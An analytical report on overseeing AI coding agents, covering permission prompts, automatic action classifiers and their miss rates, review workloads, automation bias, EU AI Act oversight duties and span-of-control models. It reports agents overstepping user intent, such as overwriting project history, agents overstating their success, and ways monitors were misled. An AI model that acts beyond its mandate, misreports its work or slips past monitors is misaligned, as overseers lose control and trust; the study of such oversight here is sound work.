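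To find out whether people were reading the permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so having a person review every prompt as well would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

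The testers had no work of their own to lose, and a developer would presumably look harder at a command that could delete their own database. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only about 41% of them. The comparison also leaves out safe commands, which is a more serious problem. A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command, so the 89% means little without a false alarm rate.

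Many users had already stopped approving each command individually. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for commands, and many of these permissions were so broad that almost any command could run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

### What replaced the prompts

In auto mode, a separate classifier model judges the agent's riskier actions. In the version that Anthropic's engineering post describes, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. Edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later, also go ahead. The classifier checks the rest, including commands and anything that sends data elsewhere. A quick first pass flags whatever looks doubtful, and a slower second pass checks it again. The classifier sees the user's messages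 and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

| What the classifier judged | Number of actions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
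| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate in the second row could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If it is 17% and one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier blocks about four safe actions per 1,000 and has an 83% chance of blocking the dangerous one, so roughly one block in six is correct. A person who reviewed only blocked actions would find something wrong far more often than one who read every prompt.

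Most of the misses that Anthropic examined involved vague instructions. The classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a shop manager who tells an agent to "tidy up the order records" hasn't specified whether it may delete any. Anthropic calls the 17% arguably a step backwards for people who read each request, and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes themselves.

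OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what the agent can reach. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. In four of the seven cases the agent found a safer alternative, which left three for the user. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of synthetic test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it is no guarantee, because testers misled it in some cases.

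Both companies tested their own products, mostly on cases they had collected or written. Still, the results are good evidence that software can take over most approvals from people who weren't reading them. Automating approvals doesn't reduce the work of review, and may well increase it. Among Anthropic's business customers, users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests than others. Heavy users may be more likely to turn it on, but somebody has to check the extra changes either way.

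### Why vague goals make review expensive

A test is a requirement that somebody has written down in a form a computer can check. A program can confirm that the daily totals in the sales report add up to the monthly total, but it can't confirm that the report treats refunds correctly until the manager has chosen a rule. This is partly why maintainers rejected code that had passed every test.

A reviewer can compare a result with an exact goal, but when the goal is vague, the reviewer also has to work out what it should have been and look for choices the agent made without mentioning them. The time this takes depends more on the number of choices than on the length of the result. If a one-page report rests on 15 unstated choices and the reviewer needs a minute to find and judge each one, the review takes 15 minutes. A second agent could save some of that time by listing the choices, but the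 reviewer still has to decide which ones are wrong.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those surveyed, 56% agreed that they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. More agreed than disagreed that code authors discuss designs with them less in advance. Interviewees explained that agents can turn ideas into working code so quickly that people try them out before discussing them. The reviewer then has to judge the design and the code together, when a short conversation might have settled the design earlier. Only about 9% of the people invited to take the survey gave usable answers, so developers who struggle with reviews may be overrepresented.

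Vague standards can also waste the time a reviewer has already spent. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, a 2026 analysis of 33,707 changes written by agents, found that 28.3% were merged immediately. In other cases, the agent abandoned the change when a maintainer gave subjective feedback. The researchers trained a model to predict which changes would take the most effort to review, using simple features such as size and file types. Maintainers with time to review 20% of the changes could use it to find 69% of the most demanding ones. The features show how complicated a change is, but not whether anybody wants it.

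### More code than reviewers can read

The most detailed record of a growing review load comes from a mid-sized software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The total number of pull requests rose faster, and reviewing also changed.

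| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Human work increased even though the percentages fell. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 by April 2026. People commented on roughly 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month while approving about twice as many without comment.

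Reviewers have limited time, which makes it less likely that an approval without comment followed a careful reading. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. Someone with eight hours can give 16 changes half an hour each, but only 15 minutes each if the number doubles. Changes labelled as AI-written were also larger at the company that He and colleagues studied, with about 56% more lines than others by the same author in the same month. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that large changes and time pressure both make reviewers miss more defects.

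Even so, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, or in fixes made after changes went in. Automated review may have made up for the missing human attention, or people may not have noticed the flaws yet, particularly in code from the last months of the study. The result comes from one company with unusually good access to AI tools, and neither measure would detect a feature that works but isn't what anyone wanted.

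*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports data from the software-analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, the pull requests were 154% larger, and review time rose by 91%. Bug counts rose by 9%, far less than the amount of code did, so the figures are better evidence of a review bottleneck than of worse code.

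AI review hasn't clearly eased the load on human reviewers. Developers told Newman and colleagues that it improved quality and speed, but those who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up. This may be because teams with the worst backlogs adopt it first, which would hide a benefit, or because the AI's comments take time to read. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a model reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Those reactions show whether developers find its comments useful, but they don't measure how many defects it misses.

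Organisations have drawn opposite conclusions. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code, while guidelines from Debian, a volunteer project that produces an operating system, require human review of every change. Under StrongDM's rule, people still have to decide what the software should do and how to test it. If the goal is too vague to test, the rule removes the last point at which someone might notice. The developers in the survey favoured a middle course, in which authors and their tools check more before asking a colleague to review.

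### The irony of automation

Long before AI agents, psychologists studied people who supervise machines that seldom fail. The best-known account is Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it as saying that the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, which leaves them least prepared to take over when they are needed most. Because the system handles the easy cases, operators get little practice before they face a hard one.

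Researchers use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and "complacency" for checking a machine less because it usually works. Both are well documented in aviation and other fields. Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts shows something similar with AI agents. Testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

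Fatigue is one explanation for the drop. Another is that after 50 harmless prompts, the testers had good reason to expect the 51st to be harmless too. A break would help with fatigue but wouldn't change that expectation. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached more prompts, in which case part of the drop would be due to fast clickers making up more of the testers who saw the later prompts.

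### Does supervising agents wear away the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that good supervision requires knowledge of the subject, critical judgement and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. People keep those abilities by using them. When an agent does the work, its supervisor has fewer chances to look for evidence or solve a problem from the start, so the abilities weaken. Beginners may never acquire them. A manager who hasn't compiled a sales report for two years may no longer remember which customers return goods in bulk, and so may miss odd refunds.

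They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later models on it. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those make the next supervisor less careful. This can happen even if no developer wants weaker supervision.

Their evidence supports some of these steps better than others. They cite studies in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. These developers checked shallowly, but a busy expert might do the same without having lost any skill. Their evidence for lasting decline comes from users' own reports and from research into other uses of AI, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing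 an essay with AI is quite different from checking an agent's work every day for a year. They argue that the feedback loop is possible, but they didn't measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that somebody has to read them, and that a wrong explanation can make people trust the agent more.

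The proposed remedies suit different causes. Breaks and rotation address fatigue. Doing some of the work without AI keeps skills in practice. Asking supervisors to write down their own answer before they see the agent's keeps the agent's answer from influencing theirs. All of these take more human time, which is already scarce, and some users dislike systems that slow them down.

Planting known errors in an agent's output takes less work and also measures what share of errors a reviewer catches. Suppose a company hides 20 errors in a month of sales reports and the manager finds three, or 15%. If the manager also found six real errors, there were probably about 40, and the manager missed about 34. This estimate assumes the real errors were as easy to spot as the planted ones. The method also works only where a right answer exists, so it can't test whether the manager would notice a refund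 rule that nobody has settled.

### Being able to intervene

Anthropic had made the main counterargument six months earlier, in its study of agent autonomy. It argued that people can oversee an agent well without approving each action, as long as they can step in when it matters. It based this partly on its finding that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. It advised regulators against requiring a person to approve each action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

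The results for permission prompts support Anthropic's view of approvals. Most actions can also be corrected afterwards. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A company could ask people to approve those and let the rest run, but at that rate an agent that took 10,000 actions a week would still produce about 80 requests.

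Data from real sessions are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Mitchell and colleagues don't defend approving everything either. They recommend limiting what an agent may do alone and reviewing related work in batches. They disagree with Anthropic about whether someone who has been watching passively can still step in at the right moment, and they criticise its approach for relying on the agent to bring the person back in. That criticism is persuasive for underspecified tasks, because agents often don't notice that anything is missing and so won't call for help. Similarly, most of the waiting in Cummings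 and Mitchell's drone experiment came from problems the operator hadn't noticed.

A stop button therefore protects the manager only from mistakes that somebody or something detects. Anthropic's experiment tested whether people catch a dangerous command when it is shown to them. To test whether people intervene during a long run, researchers would have to plant a wrong assumption early and count how many users stop the agent before it finishes.

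### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on this. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, under which developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
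- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The article doesn't require a person to approve each action. Its strictest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent that writes sales reports would almost certainly fall outside the high-risk category, but one that ranks job applicants could fall within it.

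These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI, such as safety components, in products that EU safety law already covers.

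People can plausibly do some of what the article asks, such as learn to use a stop button and reject a recommendation if they have time and authority. Monitoring is harder when an agent takes thousands of steps. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) concludes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that overseers need both adequate knowledge of the system and sufficient observation of it. Observation takes time for every run, however well trained the overseer is.

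The provision on automation bias is the weakest. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it requires only awareness. Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. The provision also places this duty on the company that provides the system, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses it, where workloads and targets affect how carefully people check. That organisation has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary skills. The provision would also be difficult to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a system usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

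There is also no agreed standard for when oversight counts as "effective", as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes. The share of planted errors that overseers catch could be part of one. If a company's overseers caught 14%, as the testers did with dangerous commands, a regulator would have good reason to doubt that their oversight was effective, even if every overseer had completed a course on automation bias.

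## Can management by exception and knowledge hierarchies guide the oversight of agents?

Long before there were AI agents, managers had more work to check than they could read. They have usually relied on management by exception, in which subordinates handle routine cases and only unusual ones reach the manager. Economists later worked out how many subordinates one manager can support this way. Whether their calculations also hold for agents depends mostly on who notices that a case is unusual.

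### What reached Taylor's manager

In *Shop Management*, first published in 1903, the engineer Frederick Taylor (1911) describes a manager swamped by letters and reports, who initials or stamps every one and believes that this keeps him in touch with the whole business. Under Taylor's "exception principle", the manager gets only short summaries that cover every part of the business and compare it with past results. An assistant goes through these first and marks the exceptions to past averages or set standards, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager can then see how things are going in a few minutes, and has time for policy and for judging the people in important posts.

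In this system the assistant, not the workers, identifies exceptions by comparing complete records of the work with standards. Taylor's standards came from timing jobs with a stopwatch, and the records came from cards that workers filled in after each job. To keep the cards accurate, *Shop Management* recommends that the office enter a worker's pay only once the card is correct.

A shop could check its sales agents in much the same way. A program could compare each daily report with earlier ones and mark any day when sales were below zero or 40% above average. It would catch the large refund that pushed Tuesday's sales below zero, whether or not the agent had detected a problem. Unusually high sales are also worth checking, because the agent may have counted some orders twice. But the program would miss a wrong time zone if every earlier report had used the same one, and it would have nothing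 to compare with the first report.

### How many workers one manager can serve

Luis Garicano's "Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production" (2000) describes a different arrangement, which economists call a knowledge hierarchy. Workers learn to solve common problems and themselves pass the rest up to managers, who specialise in them. Acquiring knowledge takes time and effort, so it isn't worth teaching every worker how to handle rare problems.

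Suppose each worker meets one problem per period and solves a share $F$ of them. A team of $n$ workers then passes up $n(1-F)$ problems, and each takes a fraction $h$ of the manager's period. The manager's time runs out when $n \times h(1-F) = 1$, so the span of control is

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-F)}.$$

If a task takes an hour and a question takes the manager three minutes, $h$ is 0.05. If workers solve 90% of their problems, the span is $1/(0.05 \times 0.1)$, or 200. If they solve only half, the span is 40. Small improvements have a large effect when $F$ is already high, because the span depends on the share of problems the workers can't solve. Raising $F$ from 90% to 95% halves that share and doubles the span to 400.

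Like fan-out, the formula assumes that the manager is busy every minute. Keeping the manager busy only 70% of the time, to avoid long queues, would reduce the span from 200 to 140.

### Exceptions the agent doesn't recognise

In Garicano's model, workers know when they are stuck. A worker who can't solve a problem produces nothing, so no one can mistake failed work for good work. An agent that doesn't know the time zone still produces a report, and someone could mistake it for a correct one.

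Let $d$ be the share of its exceptions that an agent recognises. It passes up $d(1-F)$ of its tasks and gets $(1-d)(1-F)$ of them wrong without telling anyone. The apparent span becomes

$$\frac{1}{h\,d\,(1-F)}.$$

With $h = 0.05$ and $F = 0.9$, the results are as follows.

| Exceptions recognised | Apparent span | Questions per period | Tasks silently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 20 | 0 |
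| Half | 400 | 20 | 20 (5%) |
| One in ten | 2,000 | 20 | 180 (9%) |

The manager answers 20 questions in every row and would notice no difference. This is the main weakness in comparing agents to Garicano's workers. The manager appears able to supervise more agents when they are worse at noticing their own limits, so a company that compared agents by how many one person can run would choose the wrong ones.

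If the manager answers every question correctly, the larger span of 400 agents still produces 380 good results per period, compared with 200 from the smaller team. Some companies might accept a 5% error rate for the extra output, but they can only make that choice if they know the rate.

Agents can also ask too often. Suppose an agent recognises every exception but also refers to the manager a tenth of the tasks it could have done. It then refers 19% of all its tasks, and the span falls from 200 to 105. Tasks the agent can handle are nine times as common as exceptions, so false alarms on a tenth of them take up nearly half of the manager's time.

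### How often agents recognise their own failures

The 2026 paper *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* looks at what an agent can notice by testing one on tasks in the software a company uses to run its business. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. Mistakes in the code produced error messages, but breaking a company policy usually produced nothing. In one run, the agent made up a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge and wrote working code to apply it.

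In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on 100 programming tasks with three models from late 2025. After an agent finished a task, a second agent running on the same model reviewed the code and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
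| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

When the code was wrong, 72% of the reviewers' estimates were still 70% or higher, so a company that showed a person only the work rated below 70% would have caught 28% of the failures. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, would have raised that to 55%, at a little over twice the computing cost.

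Part of that gain came from the models lowering their estimates on all work, including good work. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 12 points on failed work and 11 points on good work. The other two models lowered theirs more on failed work than on good work, though the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. Given one success and one failure, the ordinary reviewers rated the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A stricter threshold would therefore mostly have sent people more good work to check.

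Newer models fail less often on tasks like these, which reduces silent errors even if $d$ stays the same. But the failures in this study came from a lack of skill, and hidden tests could detect them. An agent has even less evidence of a mistake when its code works perfectly but solves a different problem from the one the manager intended.

### Agents as workers and as managers

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to Garicano's model to see who would gain from it. People differ in their knowledge $z$, the share of problems they can solve without help. They can work alone or join firms in which one "solver" helps a group of workers. AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge, $z_{AI}$. Computing power is plentiful, so human time is scarce by comparison.

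Autonomous agents can be workers or solvers, whereas non-autonomous ones can only give advice. The outcome also depends on how the agents' knowledge compares with people's.

| Type of AI | Effect on people's jobs | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, knows as much as a human worker | Some workers become solvers | The most knowledgeable, and the least knowledgeable only if the AI is good enough |
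| Autonomous, knows as much as a human solver | Some solvers become workers | The most and the least knowledgeable |
| Non-autonomous | The least knowledgeable work with AI advice | Mainly the least knowledgeable |

Non-autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable people most because it advises them without competing for their work. The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI, which gives them cheap workers to supervise. People whose knowledge matches that of an autonomous AI always lose. A government that restricts AI to giving advice reduces inequality but also lowers total output, because some computing power sits idle.

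In the model, a person who supervises agents earns $n(z - z_{AI})$, where $n$ is the span, $z$ and $z_{AI}$ are the shares of problems that the supervisor and the agents can solve, and the value of one solved problem is 1. Suppose the agents solve 90% of problems and the span is 200. A supervisor who can solve 95% earns $200 \times 0.05$, or 10, and one who can solve 92% earns 4. Most of the reward comes from the large span, which unrecognised exceptions inflate. The model has no silent errors, so it probably overstates both what supervisors of autonomous agents would earn and how much output autonomy would add.

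Hiring at Anthropic shows some early signs of the pattern in the table's first row. According to Hochstein, the company is hiring fewer junior engineers, who usually carry out well-defined tasks, and its hiring managers look for good judgement and the ability to work independently. But a single AI company is weak evidence about the wider economy, and its hiring could change for other reasons.

### When the manager knows the goal but not the work

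A solver in these models can solve every problem that the workers can, and some that they can't. The shop manager, by contrast, may be unable to write any of the program that produces the sales report. The agent needs the manager to tell it the rule for refunds, which the manager can do without technical skill.

The formula can still apply after this change if $F$ is the share of decisions that the agent would make the way the manager wants, and $h$ is the time the manager needs to state a preference. But three other parts of the theory fit less well.

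In the model, a firm with too many exceptions can hire another solver, but the shop can't hire someone else who already knows how the manager wants to treat refunds. The manager can let an assistant choose the rule, but must then accept the assistant's choice.

Garicano's managers also solve problems that anyone with enough knowledge could solve. But if a manager hasn't decided how to treat refunds, nobody can answer a question about them from knowledge alone.

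The third difference is how well the reviewer can check the work. An experienced engineer reviewing a junior's work can spot mistakes the junior never mentioned, but a manager who doesn't understand the agent's code can judge only the finished report and may not see that a line in the program drops some of the orders.

It therefore helps to separate exceptions that need more skill from those that depend on what the person wants. The first kind can go to a more capable model. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a small model should hand over a task partway through, based on a running estimate of the model's chance of success. The best rule is to hand over when the estimate crosses a threshold, which changes as the work proceeds. In a small initial test with two coding models, handing over during the work did better than checking the answer afterwards at the same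 cost. The test confirmed two of Shaikh's three predictions.

If the small model sends a larger model a question about a refund rule that only the manager knows, the manager may just get a more convincing guess. A hierarchy of models can therefore spare the manager technical questions but leave questions about the goal unanswered.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Ide and Talamàs note that a firm in their model would never use the same AI as both worker and solver, because the solver would know nothing that the worker didn't. Companies routinely use one AI in both roles, and it can help. A copy that hasn't seen the first agent's reasoning may notice a slip, and the bug-hunting reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues tested found problems that ordinary reviewers missed. In one case, a one-line fix failed after an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunter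 had given it 25%, because another part of the program would still leave out the missing information.

The benefit of adding a reviewer agent depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the worker agent's. Suppose the worker gets 5% of tasks wrong without noticing, and the reviewer generally catches half of all mistakes. If the two agents make mistakes independently, 2.5% of tasks remain wrong. If the reviewer misses the same mistakes as the worker, 5% remain wrong, and the manager may trust the results more because they have been reviewed.

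A model from a different company won't necessarily give an independent judgment. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict success before the work began, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs in the finished code, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. A second opinion is more useful if the reviewer has a reason to disagree, such as being asked to find bugs.

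Identical mistakes do more damage, but they are also easier to correct. If 200 copies of a model misunderstand the refund rule in the same way, the manager needs to find only one example and can correct all of them with one instruction. With 200 clerks who misunderstand it in different ways, the manager has to find and correct each misunderstanding.

### The right to decide and real control

A manager who receives a report can always reject it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". When a subordinate knows much more than the boss, the boss keeps formal authority but the subordinate has real authority.

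In their model, the boss learns enough to choose independently with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$. An informed boss picks the best option, worth $B$. An uninformed boss accepts the subordinate's recommendation, since picking blindly would probably turn out worse. The recommended option is worth $\alpha B$ to the boss on average, where $\alpha$ measures how closely their preferences match. Before subtracting the cost of the boss's effort, the boss can expect

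$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

Suppose the best version of a report is worth 100 to the manager, the agent has a recommendation 90% of the time, and $\alpha$ is 0.7. If the manager studies one report in five, the average value is 70.4. With four times as many agents, the manager can study only one in 20, and so has real authority over very few reports despite having formal authority over all of them. But the average falls only to 64.9, and the manager gets four times as many reports, so accepting most of them unread can be sensible even for someone with no approval fatigue.

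Suppose the instructions are vague and $\alpha$ is only 0.3. The same cut in attention lowers the average from 41.6 to 30.7, a loss twice as large. A manager who can study only a few reports should therefore choose the ones with the vaguest instructions.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, $\alpha$ is below 1 because subordinates are people with interests of their own, such as an easier job or a better career. An agent that picks the wrong time zone has usually just misunderstood. The difference matters because subordinates in the model put more effort into finding good projects when their boss is too busy to overrule them, so in a sense the best organisations always have overloaded managers. The chance that someone will reject its report presumably doesn't make an agent search less carefully. Overloading a person who supervises agents therefore loses the same control without gaining that extra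 effort.

### Layers in use now

*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes one of the most elaborate hierarchies of agents so far. Groth, a developer, is the only person at Cindori, which makes Mac apps. Each result, such as a bug fix, has an "owner" agent responsible for it. An orchestrator for each product or area hands out the work, collects questions from the owners and brings decisions to Groth. Another orchestrator sits above these and does none of the work itself. It sends new tasks to the right area, follows up on stalled work and writes a digest each morning of what needs Groth's attention. A fresh agent reviews finished code before it is merged.

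In two weeks, the company's projects received 5,001 commits. One product alone had 662 sets of changes merged in five days, or about 132 a day. At five minutes each, reading them would have taken 11 hours a day, so Groth must have left most of the checking to agents. Even so, Groth says the person is still the bottleneck. Commit counts are a poor measure of value, and Groth doesn't report how many mistakes got through.

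The hierarchy also depends on how well the agents in the middle delegate. Groth used a similar arrangement with an earlier model for about a month, but often had to go into individual threads to sort things out. With a newer model, the same arrangement worked much better.

Groth's top orchestrator resembles Taylor's assistant, but Taylor's summaries covered the whole business, including departments that reported no problems. The orchestrator's digest covers only what needs a decision, so it can leave out a task when no agent has noticed anything wrong. A company could easily fix this by adding a line for every finished task, giving the agent's assumptions and a comparison with similar work. Someone would have to read the lines, but a program could sort them by how unusual they look.

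The agents that Anthropic's employees built to sort other agents' requests have the same gap. Unless they also inspect the work, they can queue only the questions that other agents ask.

Some designs use fixed rules to make the final decision about handing a task to a person. In the customer-service agent described in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), signals from the conversation can trigger a proposal to hand over. A program outside the model then decides, using records such as how many times the agent has already asked for clarification. One angry word from a customer isn't enough to cause a handover. The fixed rules make the agent's behaviour more predictable, but they apply only after a handover has been proposed.

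*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a standard way for agents to decline a decision. The agent gives a reason, such as too little evidence or a limit on its authority, and a coordinating program forwards the case to the right person. For a small ambiguity, the agent can ask a question with set options and a default that applies if nobody answers in time. The proposal treats a high rate of declined decisions as a sign of missing tools, unclear policies or badly set limits. A very low rate is just as suspect, because the agents could be excellent or could be missing their own mistakes.

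### Experiments on when agents pass decisions up

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight models decide whether to act or ask. The models predicted human choices, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or which of two films a viewer would prefer. They then chose whether to act on the prediction or leave the decision to a person. Most scenarios included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases, so the models had a good estimate of their chance of being right.

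Even with the same information, the models had very different thresholds for escalating a decision. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its decisions when the chance of being right was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Two other models escalated so often that their estimated thresholds were above 100%. Neither size nor design predicted the threshold. A company that switches to another model from the same family could therefore double the number of questions its manager receives, or eliminate most of them, even if its instructions stay the same.

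Most models also misjudged their own accuracy when they didn't get the statement. They were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and situation. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one group of loan decisions and overestimated it by 27 points in one group of comments.

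DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the behaviour. In this test, the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for asking, so a model should have asked whenever its chance of being right was below 75%. The table shows how often two models made the better choice.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
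| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

Training worked better still. Qwen3.5-9B learned to write out the expected cost of acting before it decided, and it chose correctly in nearly every case, even on film choices, which its training had left out. But when the researchers removed the statement about accuracy, the trained model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. With a cost ratio of four, it then made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. It still couldn't estimate the probability that it had learned to use. This kind of training can therefore cut unnecessary questions, but it may do little to raise $d$ in the span formula.

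The models did better at recognising decisions that obviously weren't theirs to make. In dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, the six models tested left 68% to 100% of the decisions to a person, whatever the statistical rule suggested. An agent is less likely to treat the choice of a time zone as the manager's decision, because it doesn't look like a question of values.

Another approach is to have a separate system check the agent for problems. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) adds a small model that reads what a coding agent writes and predicts whether its next action will run without an error. This reduced the share of failed actions by 6 to 8 percentage points and the agent's token use by 14% to 19%. The result shows that an outside model can detect some problems without access to the agent's internal workings. However, the model learned from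 errors that the computer reports, and the computer doesn't report an error when an agent misunderstands the goal.

### Exceptions by stakes, and samples of the rest

If agents recognise only some of their exceptions, a company needs other ways to decide what a person sees. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says an agent should refer an action to a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, it is irreversible, or it would cost more than a set limit. The first condition depends on the agent's judgement of itself. A program can check the other two from the action alone, so they still work when the agent is confident but wrong.

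Suppose agents handle 1,000 tasks, refer 5% of them to a manager and get another 5% wrong without noticing. In 20 of the tasks, a mistake does 100 times as much harm as in the others. The ordinary tasks contain 49 unnoticed mistakes and the important ones contain one, so the total loss is 149 units, counting an ordinary mistake as one unit. Sending all 20 important tasks to the manager raises the number of questions from 50 to 69, or by 38%. If the manager catches the mistake, the loss falls by 100 units, or about two thirds.

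The rule depends on the list of what counts as important. Creating a sales report is reversible and costs almost nothing, but the manager may use it to decide how much stock to buy. For vague tasks, the list should therefore include choices that change the result a lot. An agent could calculate the report under both time zones and ask only if the totals differ by more than 1%. This works only for choices that somebody has thought to list, so it would miss the refund rule until the manager had seen that rule cause trouble.

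Sampling covers what the list leaves out. The manager picks finished tasks at random from those the agents considered routine and checks them carefully. The sample catches few mistakes directly, but it lets the manager estimate how common they are, which the 20 questions per period can't do. Time spent checking reduces the span, though. The table continues the earlier example, in which agents recognise half of their exceptions. It assumes that a check takes as long as answering a question and always finds any mistake.

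| Share of routine work checked | Span | Periods needed for a 95% chance of finding a silent mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | Never |
| 1% | 336 | 18 |
| 5% | 205 | 6 |
| 10% | 138 | 5 |

Checking 5% of the routine work brings the span back almost to 200, the figure Garicano's formula gives for agents that recognise every exception. If a check takes three times as long as an answer, which seems plausible for a vague task, the span falls to about 104. Checking 10% instead of 5% finds the first mistake only slightly sooner, because the manager can then supervise fewer agents, and they produce less work to sample.

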